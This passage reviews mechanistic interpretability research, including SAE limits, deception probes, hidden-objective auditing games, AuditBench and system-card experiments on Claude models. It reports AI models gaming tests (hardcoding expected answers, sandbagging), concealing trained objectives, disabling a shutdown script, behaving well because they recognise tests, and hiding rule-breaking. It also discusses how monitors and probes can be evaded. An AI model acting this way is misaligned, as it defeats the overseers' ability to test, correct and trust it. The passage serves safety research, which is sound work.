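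*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. The method makes altered copies of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then compares the internal activations of the two families, each consisting of a model and its copies. The score is close to 1 if the two families' activations are indistinguishable. Sun and Toneva tested the method on 600 small transformers, each built to use one of six known procedures for deciding whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the procedures sorted the numbers and two counted them. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01.

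They also tried sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Pythia models of very different sizes scored high when compared with one another, which suggests that researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. The comparison is limited as safety evidence, though, because it covers only this task and the 200 sentences used. Two models could match on all of them and still differ in a branch that none of the sentences triggers.

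### Interventions and labels that mislead

Swapping activations is a stronger test than watching outputs, but a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. This happens when the swap activates a dormant pathway, a connection that could affect the output but that the network does not normally use. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

A network with three neurons can show the effect. Suppose its task is to output whatever number it receives. The first neuron holds the number but has no connection to the output. The second connects to the output with a weight of 2, but its activation is always 0 in normal use. The third holds the number and passes it to the output. An input of 10 gives activations of 10, 0 and 10, and an input of 0 gives 0 for all three.

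Now a researcher runs the network on 0 but replaces the average of the first two neurons with their average from the run on 10, keeping the difference between them unchanged. That average is 5, so both neurons now have an activation of 5, and the output is 2 × 5 + 0 = 10. Neither neuron affects the output in normal use, but because the swap worked perfectly, the researcher may conclude that they carry the number.

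Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose search method could find such combinations, replied in 2024. One of their arguments, according to Méloux and colleagues, was that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once both sides state what they want an explanation for.

The difference would matter for a safety monitor. A monitor that reads the average of the first two neurons gives the right answer today because the first neuron happens to hold the number. But the model's output does not depend on that neuron, so further training could change what the neuron holds without changing the model's behaviour. The monitor would then be wrong, and no test of the model's outputs would reveal the error.

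Even a feature that researchers can easily label may not reflect anything the model learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained transformers, whose weights were random. In many settings the features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models. One plausible reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. If a random network turns the word "river" into roughly the same activations each time, an SAE can find a feature for "river".

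So a feature with a clear label may describe the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommended using random networks as a routine control. The Texas features had passed a harder test, because changing them changed the model's answer.

Barez and colleagues respond to this lack of agreed standards with a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims. It has five dimensions and a protocol that combines them, so an explanation cannot pass on a single score. Their survey also distinguishes sufficient circuits, which can produce the behaviour alone, from necessary ones, without which the behaviour fails. All 85 XOR circuits are sufficient, but a neuron that appears in only some of them isn't strictly necessary, because another circuit in the network can do the task without it. Evidence that a circuit "reproduces the behaviour" therefore doesn't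 establish whether the model would still behave that way without that circuit.

Barez and colleagues list known weaknesses of SAEs, including features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. They also treat false confidence from a partial or mistaken explanation as a safety risk in its own right. A developer who trusts a wrong explanation may drop a precaution they would otherwise have kept.

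### How hard it is to find a circuit

A natural way to choose among many circuits is to look for the smallest. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ possible subsets of parts, so trying them all is impractical for all but very small networks. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a better method could find the smallest circuit quickly, and proved that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple networks. In practice, researchers use approximate searches that are not guaranteed to find the best circuit.

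All such results depend on unproved assumptions about computation. One well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026.

This does not affect the NP-hardness results, which do not rely on ETH. A search for circuits is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in a large class called NP. Most experts think this is impossible, but the question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

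Other results concern whether the search becomes easy when some quantity, such as the size of the circuit or the depth of the network, is small. The standard hardness proofs for this question assume a different conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies this conjecture, which was a main reason for believing it. The refutation of ETH removes that reason but does not disprove the conjecture, so these results still hold if the conjecture is true. Any claim that used ETH to conclude that the search must take exponential time is no longer supported.

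The practical difference is small so far. A method that takes 2^√n steps is faster than exponential, but for a network of a million parts it would still need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. However, hardness proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer quickly. A safety argument needs a circuit that matches the model on every relevant input, not necessarily the smallest circuit. Checking that match is a verification problem of the kind Reluplex addressed for drones.

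### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Even a correct explanation may cover only part of what a model computes. With SAEs, this gap has a definite size. An SAE describes a list of activations x as

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

where dᵢ is the pattern for feature i, aᵢ is how active that feature is, and ε is whatever remains. (SAEs also add a constant term, which makes no difference here.) The remainder, called the reconstruction error, has no labels, but the model goes on using it.

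One way to measure how much ε matters is to delete it by giving the later layers the reconstruction instead of the real activations. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated that, with the best SAEs of the time, a model treated this way usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for an SAE at a single layer, and tracing a circuit through many layers requires many SAEs.

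Published figures often made the loss look small. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0. It rises to 10 if a layer is switched off, and to 2.4 if the layer's output is replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. A paper could report that the SAE "recovers 95 per cent" of the layer's contribution. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 can undo most of the improvement from a large amount of training, because each further reduction in error takes far more compute than the last. SAEs have changed since 2024, so Bushnaq's estimate applies to older ones, but this way of reporting the loss is still flawed.

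The contents of ε matter more than its size. SAE training reduces the average error over ordinary text. A pattern that is active on one word in ten million, as a hidden trigger would be, contributes almost nothing to that average, so training does little to give it a feature of its own.

If an explanation accounts for 99.9 per cent of a model, running only the explained part would in principle remove any deceptive mechanism in the other 0.1 per cent. However, the model would lose some performance, and the remaining features may mean more than their labels. The exact value of each aᵢ is a number with many digits, and the later layers can respond to differences in it that the label "Texas" doesn't describe.

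### Nanda's argument about proving a negative

Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once thought the field was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against this view in May 2025. The case for interpretability had been that a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs its testers want, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda accepted that outputs are weak evidence, but objected that people were holding interpretability to a more lenient standard than behavioural tests.

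Nanda's central point is that when researchers search a model for a deceptive mechanism and find none, they can't tell from that result whether the model is free of one. The mechanism may not exist, it may be in the part of the model they failed to reconstruct, or they may have labelled its features as harmless. Nanda asked whether one would have to understand 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent before ruling deception out.

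A little probability shows what an empty search is worth. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such a mechanism. Let s be the chance that the search would find it if it were there, and assume that the search never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden mechanism is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)}{0.1\,(1-s) + 0.9}$$

If s is 0.99, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. If s is 0.5, it falls only to about 5 per cent. If the method cannot detect this kind of mechanism, the probability stays at 10 per cent. Researchers can estimate s for mechanisms they planted themselves, but one that arose in ordinary training, in a model capable of hiding it, may be much harder to find.

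*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that a search which starts from a list of candidate algorithms cannot discover one that is not on the list. Nanda said that models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy special cases. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, would be in the clean part, but said he could not be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the available tools miss it.

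These problems do not undermine findings that something is present in a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining individual neurons helped show how. Here interpretability gave good reason to reject the claim that the knowledge was gone, which is much easier than supporting such a claim.

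Nanda's one caveat to his forecast was that he did not feel able to predict what would happen if large numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability.

### Neurons that are easier to read than expected

AI agents now do some of that work, and some of what they have helped find is encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata had helped establish the usual view that superposition makes neurons unreadable.

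Its most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata attributes the other things that were hard to interpret in that model largely to flaws in its design and to poor tools. With a better design and the same training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

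A neuron's "poles" are the positive and negative directions of its activity. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparent oddities arise because a neuron's job spreads to related inputs during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still need explaining.

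In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones that a second model had predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could repair.

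Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron looks incoherent if judged by the texts that activate it, but it has a single effect on the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still interpret them.

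If these findings hold up, researchers could avoid the weakness of studying a stand-in for the model. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so researchers would not need to train a second network such as an SAE, whose features change with its random start and whose reconstructions contain errors. Some gaps remain, because Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations and their descriptions did not repair 27 per cent of the damage, but researchers can measure these gaps directly on the model.

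The findings would not guarantee that a network's behavior has only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues worked with single neurons, in networks with nothing to untangle, and still found tens of thousands of explanations for XOR. Someone could also know the function of every neuron without knowing what the neurons do together. A mechanism for deceiving testers could consist of neurons with ordinary functions, such as detecting dates, exam questions and requests for code.

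The number of neurons involved is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 per cent standard to 23 open models. For each piece of text, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. An explanation of how the largest model produces a single word would have to account for all of these neurons or show why most of them can be ignored.

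A complete explanation also has to cover parts other than neurons. Transformer layers pass information along a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects no superposition in the neurons but something like it in the residual stream. Attention heads also need their own explanation, as they did in the network that picked the largest of four numbers.

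Other researchers doubt that the change is as large as it looks. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, because labelling a neuron requires much less understanding than explaining how the model uses it.

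When someone claims that a model lacks a particular mechanism, the main concern is the neurons that nobody understands. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 per cent that are not understood amount to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Most of these probably do nothing of interest, but a reviewer would need some reason to believe that none of them do.

Such a claim would need a complete account, and Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking one. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

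## Experiments comparing interpretability tools with simpler methods

Researchers can test whether an interpretability tool is useful without settling whether its explanations are complete. They compare the tool with a simpler method, called the baseline, on a task whose answer they know because they labelled the data or planted the answer in a model. If the tool finds 90 per cent of harmful requests but a baseline that costs much less to run finds 99 per cent, the baseline is the more useful method for that task.

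### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published such a comparison, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

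The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a list of activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means "harmful". For the SAE version, the researchers limited the probe to between 1 and 50 of the SAE's features. They expected this limit to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with a few meaningful features should have to rely on the concept itself rather than on the accidental patterns a plain probe can learn from its training data.

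The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and kept 3,850 others for the final test, drawn from different datasets and using different jailbreaks. Some test prompts were harmless but looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

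Both probes used the same layer of the same model, so the difference came from the SAE and the limit on features. To separate these two causes, Smith and colleagues trained an unrestricted linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored only about 0.002 lower than the plain probe, which used the real activations, on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. So some of the information the plain probe relied on was in the SAE's reconstruction error.

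The SAE had been useful earlier, while the researchers were preparing the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such accidental differences before the comparison, which presumably helped the plain probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested many more tasks, using 113 labelled datasets. They also tested four harder conditions: little data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test inputs that differed in kind from the training inputs. They asked whether choosing between SAE probes and ordinary methods gave better results than using ordinary methods alone. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. The team's summary, *Takeaways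 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as substantially more negative than those the team had posted a few months before.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods exposed flaws in a dataset about as well as SAEs did. For example, someone can read the texts that most strongly activate a plain probe, and might have found the question marks that way.

These experiments favour plain probes when there are labelled examples of the thing to be detected. An SAE doesn't need labels, so it might still help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

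### A contest to find a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested that situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, the automatic scorer used in training, even where those scores are wrong. Invented documents in the training data described supposed flaws in the scoring, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the language model not to reveal its objective when asked. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

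Three teams had the model's weights and its training data. They could run SAEs and other internal tools, search the training data and experiment with prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, as a customer would. Only the first three teams found the objective.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites this result in favour of interpretability, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than "the team denied data access". But access to weights, training data and tools varied together, so the fourth team's failure does not show which of them mattered. The training data contained documents about the quirks the model had learned to exploit, and someone who found those documents had most of the answer without looking inside the model. Marks and colleagues found that semantic search,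 which retrieves texts by meaning, was a good baseline for the SAE.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes a later contest to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the ones that did. Prompting failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models well. Probes and other internal methods showed more promise, but the first team could train models in ways that made these methods' results misleading. Retraining a model on a single correct demonstration brought out its full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

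### AuditBench

Contests between people are slow, and players cannot repeat them once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a version of the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

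The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through 40,000 invented documents about the model. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using a milder or a stronger method. The milder method trained the model on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method also penalised the answers that had revealed it. Applying every combination of planting and training methods to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

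The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in every condition except the baseline it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described it. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Only the tool changed between conditions, so differences in the results show what each tool added for this agent.

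With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools all worked from outside the tested model, using a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned the replies. The agent succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs with a tool that made the tested model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, 53.2 per cent with one that made it write the user's next message, and 51.6 per cent with one that supplied the opening words of its reply. Without the helper, the same three techniques gave success rates between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat. In those runs, the agent often failed to use the techniques or used them with poor prompts.

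The five internal tools included SAEs and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two of the other tools used steering, which adds a pattern to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against revealing it | Internal tools compared with chat alone (average) |
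|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Milder | About the same |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Internal tools had their best results on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. The SAE showed active features for AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Making that model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in nearly every run, because the invented users repeatedly said they worked for Anthropic.

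The agent could also fail to use the right clue when a tool supplied it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE showed features closely related to this behaviour, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour that they did not have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

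Better agents may change some of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that how a tool is packaged for the agent may matter less as agents become more capable. But a more capable agent would also get more out of prompting, so the internal tools would not necessarily gain an advantage.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find in a model's internals. Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. An agent that compared activations before and after such training identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that only used prompts. However, this method requires a copy of the model from before the training, and a goal that developed gradually over a whole training run may not leave such a compact trace.

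All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The agent's success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across tools on the hardest group, which had behaviours planted through conversations and the stronger training against revealing them. If a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, a search with this success rate that finds nothing lowers that chance only to about 8 per cent, even if the search never raises a false alarm.

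### Probes for deception

An auditor who already knows what to look for can use a probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3. One training set contained simple pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. Another used short role-plays. They then tested the probes in more complex scenarios, including one in which the model acts as a trader and conceals that it used inside information.

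The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across scenarios. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. As in the DeepMind experiment, plain probes did better than probes on SAE features.

These are high scores, but the 1 per cent figure comes from chats that have nothing to do with deception. An honest trader who discusses inside information might set off the probe more often. The paper concludes that the performance is not yet good enough for a robust defence. Seth and Sankarapu add that outside auditors usually lack the weights and activations needed to run such a probe.

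Even if the 1 per cent figure holds everywhere, most alarms can be false when deception is rare. Suppose a model produces a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 per cent finds 95 of the 100. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest responses, which is about 10,000 false alarms. In general, if s is the share of deceptive responses caught, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of all responses that are deceptive, the probability that a flagged response is deceptive is

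$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With s = 0.95, f = 0.01 and b = 0.0001, about 0.9 per cent of alarms are real, or roughly one in 106. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

The probe would still be useful as a first filter. A company cannot have people read a million responses, but it could run a slower, more expensive check on 10,000. If that check were as accurate as the probe and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms, which people could read in a day or two. Unrelated mistakes are a strong assumption, though, because two detectors trained on the same staged lies may well fail on the same responses.

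The five missed responses matter more for a claim that deception is absent. If a monitor misses 5 per cent of deceptive responses at random, a model that deceives ten times will almost certainly be caught at least once. But if the misses are all of one kind, a model that deceives in that way may never be caught.

### Staged and unstaged deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes transferred from simple instructed lies to more elaborate scenarios. In one, the prompt told the model to underperform deliberately on questions about dangerous capabilities, but the insider-trading scenario contained no instruction to deceive. The probes' success in the insider-trading scenario is some evidence that they detect more than a reaction to being told to deceive. However, the researchers had also designed these scenarios and knew which responses to call deceptive. A model that deceives for reasons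 of its own, in a situation nobody designed, may not produce the same pattern of activations.

To measure this, researchers need natural examples with reliable labels, which are hard to get. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest using cases such as a model's answer when someone asks whether it faked its tests. Researchers would first have to establish that the false answers are deception rather than error. Nanda and colleagues accept that postponing work on lie detection until better examples exist would be reasonable. They also warn that a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a written plan to lie, could score very well on a benchmark but fail to detect strategic deception.

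The researchers' own investigation shows why examples are difficult to label. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. A researcher collecting natural examples might have labelled this as resistance, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

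Reading the written reasoning and changing the prompt were enough to show this, so nobody had to examine the activations. A probe trained on the mistaken label would have learned to detect confused models.

### How two laboratories changed their aims

Smith and colleagues had already announced in March 2025 that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. They did not regard one failed task as decisive, but several other groups had reported poor results for SAEs at about the same time, on probing, steering models and removing knowledge from them. The team argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find important tasks on which they beat simple methods.

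In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues from the same team reported a broader change of aim, from fully reverse-engineering networks to what the team called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on present models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately and with how few features they reconstructed activations. Those scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful, and the team learned far more from the comparisons with baselines.

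Nanda and colleagues also gave technical reasons for doubting the older aim. The reconstruction error of SAEs shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts tend to compensate, so an ablation can make an important part look unimportant. Current models act over many steps and use outside tools, so there is much more computation to explain. Nanda and colleagues still recommend SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but they no longer believe that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that only test it.

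Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026, partly for a different reason. Lindsey writes that tests which rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative, because more of the computation doesn't appear in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than Anthropic's earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to improve monitors that read activations directly, and to use internal tools to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

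This affects how far the earlier comparisons still apply, because internal tools lost to simple methods on models whose outputs revealed a lot. In the shutdown investigation, the simple method was to read the model's reasoning, which would not have worked if the model had resolved the conflict without writing anything down. Internal tools could win a future comparison only because the simple methods had become less effective, without becoming more accurate themselves. Such a win would not justify a stronger safety claim based on those tools.

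### The dispute over full understanding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued against the whole programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), before either laboratory announced a wider change. The essay treats neural networks as complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. If a paragraph could explain what such a model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same. A short explanation of a large model must therefore leave things out, and it is likely to leave out the unusual cases in which safety failures occur.

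Hendrycks also points to weaknesses in the field's earlier results. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision, but some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, performs one task, and found a group of components that seemed to perform it. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

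The essay recommends studying patterns across many neurons without tracing the mechanism that produces them. The success of plain linear probes supports this, because they find such patterns. The AuditBench results are less favourable, since steering towards honesty uses the same type of pattern and did worse than any other tool. The argument about unusual cases also applies to these methods, because a single pattern for "deception" is an even shorter summary of a model than a circuit is and can omit just as many exceptions.

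Some researchers object to judging the field by such comparisons. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research carries extra burdens that its baselines do not, so only work that improves a score survives, whether or not it produces understanding. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. This is a fair defence of basic research, but it does not help a developer who has to decide this year whether a model is safe to release.

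Leo Gao of OpenAI gave a more specific defence in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Gao argues that full understanding is most valuable when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao compares this to using a debugger to inspect a running program instead of guessing from what the program prints. Gao adds that researchers can measure progress by checking whether their circuits are getting smaller while still reproducing the behaviour.

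Gao's team trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. But the sparse models needed a hundred or more times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For now, the method produces small models that people can analyze, but it is too expensive for any developer to use for training a leading model.

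## Evidence from model internals in release decisions and incident investigations

Developers already use interpretability tools on the models they sell, although no one fully understands those models yet. They report the results mainly in system cards, which they publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. How much a result counts depends partly on whether anyone decided beforehand which result would stop the release.

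### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting files that incriminated it. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 per cent of its responses it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

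The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives some evidence of this from a technique that exaggerates the difference between two models. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score. The researchers replaced the new model's scores with

$$\text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

where "old" is the score from the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. If the new model gives a word a score of 2 and the old model gives it 1, then with α = 1 the exaggerated score is 3. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned one.

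To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers collected 14 patterns in the model's activations that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts. For example, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted them from the activations at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They then reran the scenarios while pushing the model's activations away from one pattern at a time.

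Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some patterns and rose to between 1 and 5 per cent for others, reaching 8 or 9 per cent in the worst cases. Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Suppressing the random features reduced mentions of tests by less, and the model never misbehaved.

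The effect depended on the type of scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. That could easily be chance, since by the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to 6 per cent. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

Anthropic could not rule out that some patterns mix recognition of tests with something closer to ethics, although the paired prompts do not mention right or wrong. The suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning, since in one run the model deleted the incriminating files without the deliberation that usually comes before misbehaviour. The researchers therefore looked for the same link in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 whose internals they had not altered. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity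 of four of the features predicted misbehaviour weakly, but better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The model's answers alone would not have established this, but it is less clear how much the finding influenced the release. Anthropic compared the 8 or 9 per cent with about 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, which was already on the market, but did not give a rate that would have stopped the release in its conclusions from the experiment. The finding informed Anthropic's overall judgement that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely among the most trustworthy models so far. Anthropic also recommended that audits of this kind become a standard part of testing before release.

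### Internal evidence about later Claude models

With Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, evidence from model internals came closer to being able to block a model's use. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of the model, the company introduced a 24-hour testing period before its own staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, and a bad enough result could have delayed internal use. They found no coherent harmful goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only after the testing period.

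The internal tools were more informative about misbehaviour that people had already noticed. While Mythos Preview was breaking rules, features associated with rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation were often active, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of notes, explains that the features came from an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic estimated which features influenced the output. One feature is labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", which may describe the situation in the text rather than the model.

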